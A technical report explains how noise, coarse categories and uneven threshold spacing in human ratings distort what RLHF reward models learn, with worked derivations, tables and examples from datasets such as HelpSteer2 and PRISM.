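# How noise, coarse categories and uneven scale spacing in human ratings affect reward models

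## From a human rating to a reward model, and three ways the rating can be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a number for how good the output is. It learns this from human judgements. Developers use it where asking a person would be too slow. They sample outputs from a language model, score them, and then either adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely or keep the best-scoring output. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model trained in the last step is called the policy, which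 is a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

Developers can often check answers to mathematics and coding problems automatically, without a human opinion, but many other requests don't allow this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity nobody can verify as they would a sum.

In such cases the reward model depends on human judgements, which can be wrong in three ways. The same person may rate the same answer differently on another day. The form may offer only five ratings, too few to record small differences in quality. And the step from 2 to 3 may represent a bigger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5. More data reduces some of these errors but not others, and those that remain may or may not change the policy's behaviour.

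### One rating task from start to finish

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also published its instructions to raters. Most of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt has two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own language models. About 1,000 people in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

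Every point on the scale has a description. For helpfulness, a 4 means that the response is extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request; a 3 leaves some room for improvement; a 2 is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal; a 1 is barely usable; a 0 is useless. In one worked example from the instructions, the user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both get a 4 for correctness, but for helpfulness the one-word answer gets a 4 and the full sentence a 3, presumably because the user had asked for a yes or a no.

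At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The team kept the three ratings in closest agreement and discarded the prompt if even those differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. All the filtering together removed roughly half of the annotations and left 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

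All these steps are meant to make raters agree, so they don't correct a flaw the raters share. If all three raters give a 3 too readily and to the same degree, their ratings agree perfectly and the filter keeps them.

To build the reward model, the team added a layer to Llama 3 70B, an open language model, that turns its internal representation of the finished response into five numbers, one per attribute. They trained the model to bring each number closer to the human rating for that attribute. For reinforcement learning, they combined three of the five numbers into a single reward, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence.

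They also used the same ratings for a method that trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs. In each pair, the response with the higher helpfulness rating became the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. The team discarded pairs in which both responses had the same rating, nearly three in ten, which left 7,221 training pairs out of roughly 10,150.

### Other ways of asking

HelpSteer2 collects absolute ratings, meaning each output gets its own score on a fixed scale. Lambert gives a typical scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). A scale from 1 to 7 works the same way. People do not always use all the categories. In the pilot phase of *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5.

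A slider offers far more positions. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to language models and rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on it. The researchers chose a slider because it lets people express how strongly they feel, and because ratings can always be converted into a ranking, but not the reverse. They acknowledged that the task is harder, which adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the same participants return two years later to rank four conversations and also rate each one on a slider from 0 to 100.

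Other projects show raters two outputs side by side and ask which is better and by how much, a format this report calls a graded comparison. The HelpSteer2 raters did this too, after their absolute ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave them three strengths in each direction, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", coded from −3 to 3. The team left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers. Raters may choose "slightly better" only if the responses do not differ in correctness or in following instructions, while one correct answer against one incorrect answer calls for "much better". Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) had four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The form in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, with "about the same" in the middle. Some pipelines combine formats.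 In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each response alone on qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the candidates side by side.

Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) point out in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that well-known RLHF projects collected feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points, and that common training methods then convert it to a two-way or three-way signal. "Much better" and "slightly better" both become "better". Some training losses, covered in a later section, keep the grade. Developers can also make binary labels from absolute ratings, as the HelpSteer2 team did, but the result may be worse than asking for a comparison. In early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that pairs made this way were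 comparatively poor for training a reward model.

### Squared error and the Bradley–Terry loss

Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating $r$ as a number, usually by minimising the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \big(s_\theta(x,y) - r\big)^2$$

If the rating is 4 and the model outputs 3.4, the loss is 0.36. If the rating is 1, the same output gives a loss of 5.76. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all ratings. A two-point miss gives four times the loss of a one-point miss anywhere on the scale, so anyone who uses this loss assumes that equal gaps between ratings reflect equal differences in quality.

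A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs. It starts from a formula for the probability that a person prefers one output to another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_1) - s_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, a lead of 3 about 95%. The loss for one labelled pair, with $y^+$ the chosen and $y^-$ the rejected output, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

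$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y^+) - s_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. A single binary label doesn't show how much better the chosen output is, so the reward model has to learn the size of the difference from how often people choose each output. If people pick one output over another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1. If they pick it 95% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 3. This kind of reward model therefore uses disagreement between raters, which would normally be called error, to estimate the size of the difference.

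### Ordinal and interval scales

Psychologists have long asked whether a rating can be treated as a distance. In 1946, Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements into four levels, two of which matter for ratings. An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour. An interval scale also gives the relative size of the gaps. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, so the step from 15 to 25 degrees is twice the step from 17 to 22.

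Ordinal and interval information differ in which changes to the scores preserve them. Any monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the scores in order, preserves ordinal information. For example, relabeling 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 50 leaves the ranking the same. Only an affine transformation preserves interval information. It multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

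Stevens's rules allow taking the median of ordinal data but not the mean. Statisticians never generally accepted this ban, and many behavioural scientists average such scores anyway, arguing that the steps on a typical scale are unequal but not wildly so. People who build reward models make the same assumption, usually without saying so. For example, HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the three closest judgements on each pair and rounded the result. Its codes run −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, so moving from "slightly better" for one response to "slightly better" for the other counts as two units, while moving from "slightly better" to "better" counts as one. That spacing may be about right, but the raters' answers don't establish it.

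A slider's many positions give it finer resolution, but they don't guarantee equal spacing. A person might still need a much larger improvement to move the handle from 80 to 90 than from 40 to 50. People may not use all the resolution either. Kagrecha and colleagues suspect that raters with a hundred-point scale might answer only in steps of five or ten.

### A model of how a rating comes about

To keep these problems apart it helps to write down a small model of a rater. Let $u$ be the latent quality of an output, which is the rater's underlying evaluation of it, on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. When the rater looks at the output on a particular occasion, a disturbance $e$ adds to $u$. It averages zero and has nothing to do with how good the output is. A scale with $K$ categories has $K-1$ thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_{K-1}$, the levels at which the rater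 moves from one category to the next. The rating is 1 plus the number of thresholds that $u + e$ exceeds:

$$r = 1 + \#\{\,k : u + e > \tau_k\,\}$$

Statisticians have long used models of this form, such as ordered probit and ordered logit. Ordinal regression estimates the thresholds from data without assuming they are evenly spaced.

The model also covers graded comparisons, where the rater evaluates the difference $u_1 - u_2$ between two outputs and the thresholds separate "much better" from "better" and so on. A binary label has one threshold, at zero. If the disturbance $e$ follows the standard logistic distribution, the probability that $u_1 - u_2 + e$ exceeds zero is $\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with latent quality in place of the score.

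Suppose three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, have latent qualities of 2, 3 and 5, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The rater uses a five-point scale with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and there is no disturbance. The ratings are then 2, 3 and 5, the same as the latent qualities. They match exactly because I chose round numbers; an answer with a latent quality of 3.3 would also get a 3. Each of the three errors changes only one part of this set-up.

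| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent quality $u$ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| No error: thresholds 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Random noise: $e$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Binning: one threshold, at 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spacing distortion: thresholds 1.5, 2.5, 2.8, 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Random noise is a change to $e$. Suppose it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A now gets a 1 or a 3 and B gets a 2 or a 4, so if each receives one rating, A scores higher than B one time in four. Real raters are also inconsistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Over many ratings, the averages for A and B settle at 2 and 3, but C's settles at 4.5 instead of 5 because the scale has no 6.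 The noise therefore averages out of $u + e$ but not always out of the ratings, and the next section works out how this affects a reward model.

Binning reduces the number of thresholds. If only the threshold at 3.5 remains, as with a thumbs-up button, A and B get the same rating. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because even a thousand perfectly steady raters would all give that same rating. Five categories lose less detail, but they still lose some. Among the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference whose two responses had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues found that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so they could see differences that the 0-to-4 scale was too coarse to record.

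Spacing distortion depends on where the thresholds lie. If one of the four thresholds moves from 3.5 down to 2.8, as it would for a rater who gives 4s easily, the ratings become 2, 4 and 5. These ratings still put the responses in the right order, but they are misleading if someone reads them as distances. B seems to be two steps above A and one step below C, when B is actually closer to A. More ratings from the same people would produce 2, 4 and 5 every time.

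Real data mix the three errors, and a table of ratings is not enough to tell them apart. The pile-up at 1 and 5 in *IntelliAsk* could mean that the questions were either very good or very bad, or that the raters' middle categories covered only a narrow band of quality, which would be a case of uneven thresholds.

### Why a shared shift or stretch is harmless

A shift or stretch of the scale that everyone shares, such as everyone being one point too generous or everyone's differences coming out twice as large as they should, is not an error in this sense, because latent quality has no natural zero or unit. If we multiply all latent qualities, disturbances and thresholds by a positive number $a$, and add a constant $b$ to the qualities and thresholds, the condition for exceeding a threshold becomes $au + b + ae > a\tau_k + b$. This is equivalent to $u + e > \tau_k$, so every rating stays the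 same.

If a developer replaces every rating $r$ by $ar + b$, with $a > 0$, the scores of the best-fitting regression reward model change in the same way. The best output stays the best, and any two policies keep their order, because the average score of each policy changes from $m$ to $am + b$. However, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the original language model, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the resulting policy as halving the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty therefore compensates for the change in scale, even without noticing it. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean from the reward, divided by the standard deviation, and then tried five penalty strengths.

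With the Bradley–Terry loss, a shift disappears even sooner, because the loss uses only the difference between two scores. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, since both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness of the method, because a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. They argue that such uncontrolled offsets make it harder to train a policy.

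This holds only if all the ratings share the same shift or stretch, and in practice they may not. HelpSteer3-Preference used annotators from two companies. Labels for general, scientific and coding tasks came from one company and peaked near "better" in both directions, while labels for multilingual tasks came from the other and peaked around the tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses closer in quality. If training explains the difference, then "better" from one group means about what "slightly better" means from the other, and no single stretch of the combined data will correct that. The harm depends on how outputs are assigned to raters. If they are assigned at random, a generous rater adds noise. But if the generous raters all work on one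 kind of prompt, a regression reward model learns to score responses to those prompts too high, and more ratings from the same people reinforce the error.

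## What a perfectly trained reward model learns from flawed ratings

Suppose a regression reward model has unlimited ratings and enough capacity to fit any function of the prompt and the output. Any error left in its scores comes from the ratings themselves, so more data or longer training won't remove it. With the rater model above, we can derive the exact score the reward model learns.

### The score is the average rating

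Take a single output that many people have rated. If the reward model gives it the score $s$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(s-r)^2\big] = \big(s-E[r]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The variance of the ratings does not depend on $s$, so the error is lowest when $s$ equals the average rating $E[r]$. A flexible enough model can match the average rating for each output separately.

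A rating is 1 plus the number of thresholds that $u+e$ exceeds, so the average rating is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. Let the disturbance $e$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The learned score is then

$$g(u) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, with $\Phi(0)=0.5$, $\Phi(1)\approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(2)\approx 0.98$.

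This is the ordered probit model with the categories averaged into one number. *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) uses ordered probit for one-to-five-star reviews and fixes the noise variance in advance, because the data cannot determine it together with the other parameters. As shown above, multiplying the qualities, noise and thresholds by the same factor changes no rating, so noise matters only relative to the distance between thresholds.

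The formula includes $\sigma$ but not the number of ratings. Noise averages out in the sense that, with $n$ ratings of an output, the error in the average due to who happened to rate it and when shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But noise also affects the shape of $g$, and more data doesn't change that shape.

### Three outputs on two scales

Suppose three outputs have latent qualities of −1, 0 and 1. Some raters have evenly spaced thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Others have thresholds at −1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so they give a 2 to a wide range of mediocre outputs and a 3 or 4 only to narrow ranges. For the middle output on the uneven scale, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the probabilities of exceeding the four thresholds are $\Phi(3)$, $\Phi(-1)$, $\Phi(-2)$ and $\Phi(-3)$. They add up to 1.18, so the score is 2.18.

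| Thresholds | Noise $\sigma$ | $u=-1$ | $u=0$ | $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | none | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Even | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Even | 1 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| Uneven | none | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Uneven | 0.5 | 1.84 | 2.18 | 3.50 |
| Uneven | 1 | 1.79 | 2.47 | 3.49 |

(On the uneven scale without noise, the best output sits exactly on the threshold at 1.0 and gets a 3. A slightly better one would get a 4.)

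With even thresholds and $\sigma = 0.5$, the reward model recovers the latent qualities almost perfectly, shifted by a harmless constant of 3. With uneven thresholds, it learns two equal gaps in latent quality as 0.34 and 1.32, so the second appears nearly four times as large as the first.

Without noise, the uneven scale gives the two worse outputs the same rating, so no reward model could learn from those ratings that one is better. Adding noise makes some of their ratings differ. At $\sigma=0.5$, each output gets a 2 about 84% of the time. Nearly all the other ratings are 1s for the worse of the two and 3s or higher for the better one, and a reward model can learn from these which is better.

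A developer who replaces each output's ratings with their median or most common value loses the disagreement between raters that would have distinguished similar outputs. Two such outputs can both become a 2, however many people rated them. HelpSteer2 kept only the ratings in closest agreement, which also removes some of this disagreement.

### Noise as dither

Audio engineers add noise, called dither, for this reason. Digital audio rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of levels. For a quiet, simple signal, the rounding error follows the signal and listeners hear it as distortion. In *Quantization and Dither* (1992), Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy simulated a pure tone only four rounding steps high. Without dither, the spectrum of the rounded signal had sharp peaks at multiples of the tone's frequency. Adding suitable noise before rounding removed the peaks, and in listening experiments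 the result sounded like a clean tone with steady hiss.

Adding noise spread uniformly over exactly one rounding step provably makes the average rounding error zero for every input, though the variance of the error still depends on the input. Adding two such noises together makes the variance constant too, but increases the total error on any single sample.

Normal noise doesn't remove the steps completely, but it comes close. On an even scale with steps of width $\Delta$ and no ends, a formula from González and Berloff (2026), in *Dynamic distortion from discretized coupling feedback in soft-spin Ising machines*, limits the remaining error in the average, apart from a constant offset, to about

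$$\frac{\Delta}{\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

once $\sigma$ is at least about a fifth of a step. Without noise, the error can reach half a step. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 of a step it is at most about 0.14 of a step, and with $\sigma$ at 0.5 only about 0.002. González and Berloff study machines that solve optimisation problems with networks of coupled physical elements, whose feedback passes through a coarse converter. In a simulated 50-element problem, coarse feedback cut the success rate from 92% to 35%. Correcting a constant offset and adding noise smaller than half a step raised it to as much as 99%.

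The noise has to be large enough to move some ratings into a neighbouring category. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) describes dither as a way to make repeated measurements of a constant signal span several levels. On the uneven scale above, the category "2" is two units wide. With $\sigma = 0.5$, separating outputs of quality −1 and 0 by two standard errors takes about a dozen ratings of each. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the two outputs' average ratings are 1.99 and 2.01, and separating them takes about 320 ratings of each.

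### Why uneven spacing survives

The slope of $g$ shows how much the score rises for a small improvement in quality:

$$g'(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \varphi\!\left(\frac{u-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. The sum counts the thresholds near $u$, giving the closest ones the most weight, so the slope is the local density of thresholds. On the even scale with $\sigma=0.5$, the slope stays close to 1 for qualities between −1 and 1. On the uneven scale, it is 0.23 at $u=-0.5$, in the long stretch without thresholds, and 1.77 at $u=1$, where three thresholds are close together. The same small improvement in quality therefore raises the reward almost eight times as much at $u=1$ as at $u=-0.5$.

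*ADC non-linear errors correction in thermal diagnostics for the LISA mission* (2009), on temperature sensors for a space observatory, describes normal noise as acting on rounding like a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation and lets slow variation through. Noise can therefore smooth out the steps of an even scale, which are rapid variation. A long stretch with few thresholds is slow variation, and noise removes it only if the noise is about as wide as the stretch. In the table, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 makes the two gaps on the uneven scale more alike, 0.68 and 1.03, but achieving this in practice would take less consistent raters, not more ratings from the same people.

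As long as $\sigma$ is above zero and the same for every output, the slope is positive everywhere, so outputs stay in the right order but the gaps between them are wrong. Psychologists have studied the effects of using such gaps anyway. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for this kind of scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as distances. They show that this can produce effects that don't exist and hide ones that do. It can even invert the difference between two groups, as Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) note in a tutorial summarising Liddell and Kruschke's arguments. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI leaderboards that average ordinal scores, and says that more data cannot fix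 the error. Each policy is a group of outputs in this sense, and the next section works out when the difference between two policies is inverted.

### Compression at the ends of the scale

Lipshitz and colleagues assume that the signal never runs past the highest or lowest level, but on a five-point scale it can. On the even scale without noise, outputs with qualities 1, 2 and 3 get ratings of 4, 5 and 5. With $\sigma=0.5$ their average ratings are 4.00, 4.84 and 5.00, and with $\sigma=1$ they are 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93. Near the top of the scale, noise can lower a rating but has little room to raise it, so it pulls down the average ratings of the best outputs. Near the bottom, it raises the average ratings of the worst outputs for the same reason.

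With noise in the ratings, the reward model scores the output of quality 3 above the one of quality 2, whereas the noiseless ratings did not distinguish them. But the second unit of improvement now adds much less reward than the first, even though the thresholds are evenly spaced. As a policy improves, more of its outputs fall in this region, and improving them further adds less and less reward.

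Compression preserves the order of outputs only if they are all equally hard to judge. Suppose one output has a quality of 2 and is hard to judge ($\sigma = 1$), while another has a quality of 1.7 and is easy to judge ($\sigma = 0.5$). Their average ratings are 4.62 and 4.65, so the worse output gets the higher score, even with unlimited data.

### Pairs made from ratings

Developers who want a Bradley–Terry reward model can turn ratings into pairs by calling the higher-rated output the winner. This preserves the order of the outputs, because if $u_1 > u_2$ and the noise is the same for both, the first output wins more often than it loses. Any monotone transformation of the ratings also leaves every winner unchanged, but using pairs does not necessarily solve the spacing problem.

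The first difficulty is that ties hide the preferences Wang and colleagues found between equally rated responses. How often ties occur depends on the thresholds. With one rating per output and $\sigma=0.5$, the even scale produces ties in 22% of pairs between neighbouring qualities. The uneven scale produces ties in 71% of pairs between −1 and 0, and in 19% of pairs between 0 and 1.

The gaps also depend on the thresholds. For a single pair of outputs, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If the developer discards ties and the dataset compares only neighbouring outputs, the even scale gives two gaps of 3.33, and the uneven scale gives gaps of 4.85 and 3.15. The first gap, which regression made too small, is now too large, because raters who give nearly everything mediocre a 2 seldom put the pair in the wrong order when they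 give the two outputs different ratings.

Counting each tie as half a win for each side reverses this again and gives 0.60 and 1.93. So the choice of how to handle ties, which looks like routine data cleaning, determines which of two equal gaps the reward model learns as larger.

### Direct comparisons

Asking people which of two outputs is better removes the rating scale and its thresholds. If each evaluation has normal noise with $\sigma=0.5$, people prefer an output of quality 0 to one of quality −1 in 92% of comparisons, and prefer one of quality 1 to one of quality 0 equally often. A Bradley–Terry model therefore learns a reward gap of 2.46 for both pairs.

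| Training signal ($\sigma=0.5$) | Gap from −1 to 0 | Gap from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, even thresholds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression, uneven thresholds | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| Pairs from ratings, even thresholds, ties discarded | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Pairs from ratings, uneven thresholds, ties discarded | 4.85 | 3.15 |
| Direct comparisons | 2.46 | 2.46 |

The gap sizes inferred from comparisons depend on an assumption about the noise. Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise, but here the noise is normal. People prefer the best of the three outputs to the worst in 99.8% of comparisons, which requires a gap of 6.06 under the model. The gaps for the other two pairs add up to only 4.92, so no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though latent quality exists and the raters are unbiased.

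*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves which reward functions remain compatible with unlimited data of a given kind. Comparisons reveal the relative size of the gaps in reward between outputs if people make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but only the order of the outputs if people never make mistakes. Such noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because a person who never makes mistakes picks the better output whether it is slightly or vastly better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on the exact form of the noise and fails for many other forms.

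When nobody knows the form, the gaps may be impossible to recover. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) calls recovering the true reward in that case "difficult, if not impossible", and proposes a training method that uses only the sign of each difference. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) doubts that a true numerical reward exists, beyond an ordering, if it can be accessed only through comparisons. It also notes that the data needed for a Bradley–Terry fit can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Under this model, the worse output wins about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 6 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. If people compare a given pair only a few times, they will probably choose the better output every time in both cases, so their answers provide little evidence of which gap is the true one.

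Asking people to choose between lotteries would answer the philosophical doubt. Skalse and colleagues also consider choices of this kind, such as output B for certain against a coin toss between A and C. A person who prefers B to the coin toss values B above the midpoint between A and C. Consistent choices between lotteries fix the value of outcomes up to an affine transformation, without any assumption about noise. The datasets described in this report don't include such choices.

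Even if the noise follows some formula, a reward model can learn the wrong quality gaps when that noise varies from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A subtly misleading answer may be far worse than a correct one, yet hurried raters split almost evenly between them. A Bradley–Terry model assigns a small quality gap in both cases.

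Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. People easily notice the difference between B and C but only faintly notice the other two differences. In one setting Xing mentions, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The majority prefers the better output in every pair. Even with unlimited data, the fitted scores put B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models, contain more circular inconsistencies of this kind than sampling noise would produce.

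Comparisons also lack information about scale that ratings provide. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider a reward model that predicts both the quality of an output and the noise in people's evaluations of it. Doubling all the qualities and noise levels leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. Fang and colleagues prove that judgements of single outputs against two known thresholds are enough to determine both quantities.

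On the uneven scale, given the thresholds, the middle output's quality can be recovered from how often it receives each category. The output exceeds the threshold at −1.5 with probability 0.9987, which is $\Phi(3)$, and the threshold at 0.5 with probability 0.1587, which is $\Phi(-1)$. The thresholds are 2 apart and the arguments of $\Phi$ are 4 apart, so $\sigma$ must be 0.5, and the quality must be $-1.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 0$. A regression reward model loses this information because it learns only the average rating. Ordinal regression uses the category frequencies and estimates the thresholds as well.

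### A theory of biased ratings

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask how much a curve like $g$ worsens a system's choices. They study a contextual bandit, in which the system sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, much as a language model sees a prompt and gives one response. The system learns from a fixed dataset. They write a human rating as $h(r,\varepsilon)$, where $r$ is now the true reward, $\varepsilon$ is normal noise and $h$ may combine them in complicated ways. They assume that the average rating $\bar h(r)$ rises strictly with $r$, so on average people still put actions in the right order.

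In the paper's main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is $r^2$. The step from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes 0.64 to 0.81, while the step from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes 0.01 to 0.04. Because of this spacing distortion, the ratings separate good actions clearly but barely separate bad ones.

They first analyse a cautious algorithm that averages each action's ratings, subtracts a penalty if the action has few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. They construct a case where the dataset covers the best actions well but others poorly, and the algorithm falls short of the best policy by a fixed fraction of the maximum reward, even with a very large dataset. This happens because extreme noise occasionally gives a rarely tried action a very high average. Ratings on a five-point form cannot be that extreme, so this result is weak evidence about reward models trained on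 them.

Their second result is more relevant because it concerns the curve itself. If every action has $n$ ratings, averaging them estimates $\bar h(r)$ with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Recovering the true reward requires inverting the curve, and where the curve is flat, a small error in the rating becomes a large error in the reward. For the $r^2$ example, Ji and colleagues prove that the loss can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it can take 16 times as many ratings instead of four. Knowing the distribution of the noise doesn't help. By contrast, the curve $g$ is never completely flat while there is noise, so it increases the data needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

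Comparisons do better under the standard assumption that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the guarantee includes a large constant, about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 1 and 100 combinations of situation and action, so the result is a better guide to the rate of improvement than to the performance to expect from a real dataset.

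Ji and colleagues then remove the advantage that the assumption gave to comparisons. They assume instead that people compare actions by $\bar h(r)$ rather than $r$, which gives both kinds of feedback the same bias. With two actions and average ratings between 0 and 1, finding the better action takes fewer than $0.25\sigma^2$ times as many ratings as comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever $\sigma^2$ is 4 or less, which corresponds to a standard deviation of up to twice the length of the scale.

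Their proofs show that comparisons have no inherent advantage. They also conclude that the success of comparisons in practice suggests people are less biased when they compare, but this is only one possible explanation and needs evidence from actual raters. The theory's only measure of an algorithm is whether it finds the best action in each situation. A strictly increasing curve never changes which action is best, so spacing distortion can slow the algorithm down but cannot permanently keep it from finding that action.

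### Where the derivation breaks down

Real reward models have limited capacity. If a network can't distinguish two outputs, it gives both the average of their ratings, weighted by how often each occurs in the data. If it can produce only a straight line where $g$ is curved, it learns the best-fitting line. On the uneven scale, with the three outputs equally common, that line gives 1.68, 2.51 and 3.34. The gaps are equal again, but the slope of the line depends on which outputs the developers sampled.

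Bradley–Terry models have the same dependence. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the true preference probabilities, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. Two companies with identical raters could therefore end up with different rewards if they compare different pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outputs, the data don't determine how scores in one group relate to scores in the other.

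The derivation also assumed a single set of thresholds. If raters have different thresholds and get outputs at random, the reward model learns the average of their curves, which is smoother than most of the individual ones. Giving each group of raters its own prompts causes lasting errors, as with the generous raters above. Suppose raters with even thresholds rate half the prompts and raters with uneven thresholds rate the other half. An output of quality 0 in the first half scores 3.00, while a better output of quality 0.5 in the second half scores 2.68. With random assignment, they would score 2.59 and 3.09, which is the right order.

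Annotators differed in this way when rating the potential harm of individual claims for *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking facts in answers to veterinary questions. Their thresholds varied substantially, which the analysis attributes to different uses of the scale rather than inconsistent scoring. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from several AI judges, gives each judge its own thresholds to account for such differences. Switching to rankings removes personal scales only if each rater sees several items. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers the extreme case of two reviewers who each rate one item, and so provide no rankings, on scales that may be entirely arbitrary.

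The most damaging failure occurs when rating errors correlate with a feature of the output, which violates the assumption that the disturbance $e$ averages zero for every output. If raters overestimate the quality of long answers by 0.5, a long answer of quality 0 gets the same score as an unbiased rating of quality 0.5, which is 3.50 on the even scale with $\sigma=0.5$. A short answer of quality 0.4 gets 3.40, so it ranks below the long answer despite being better.

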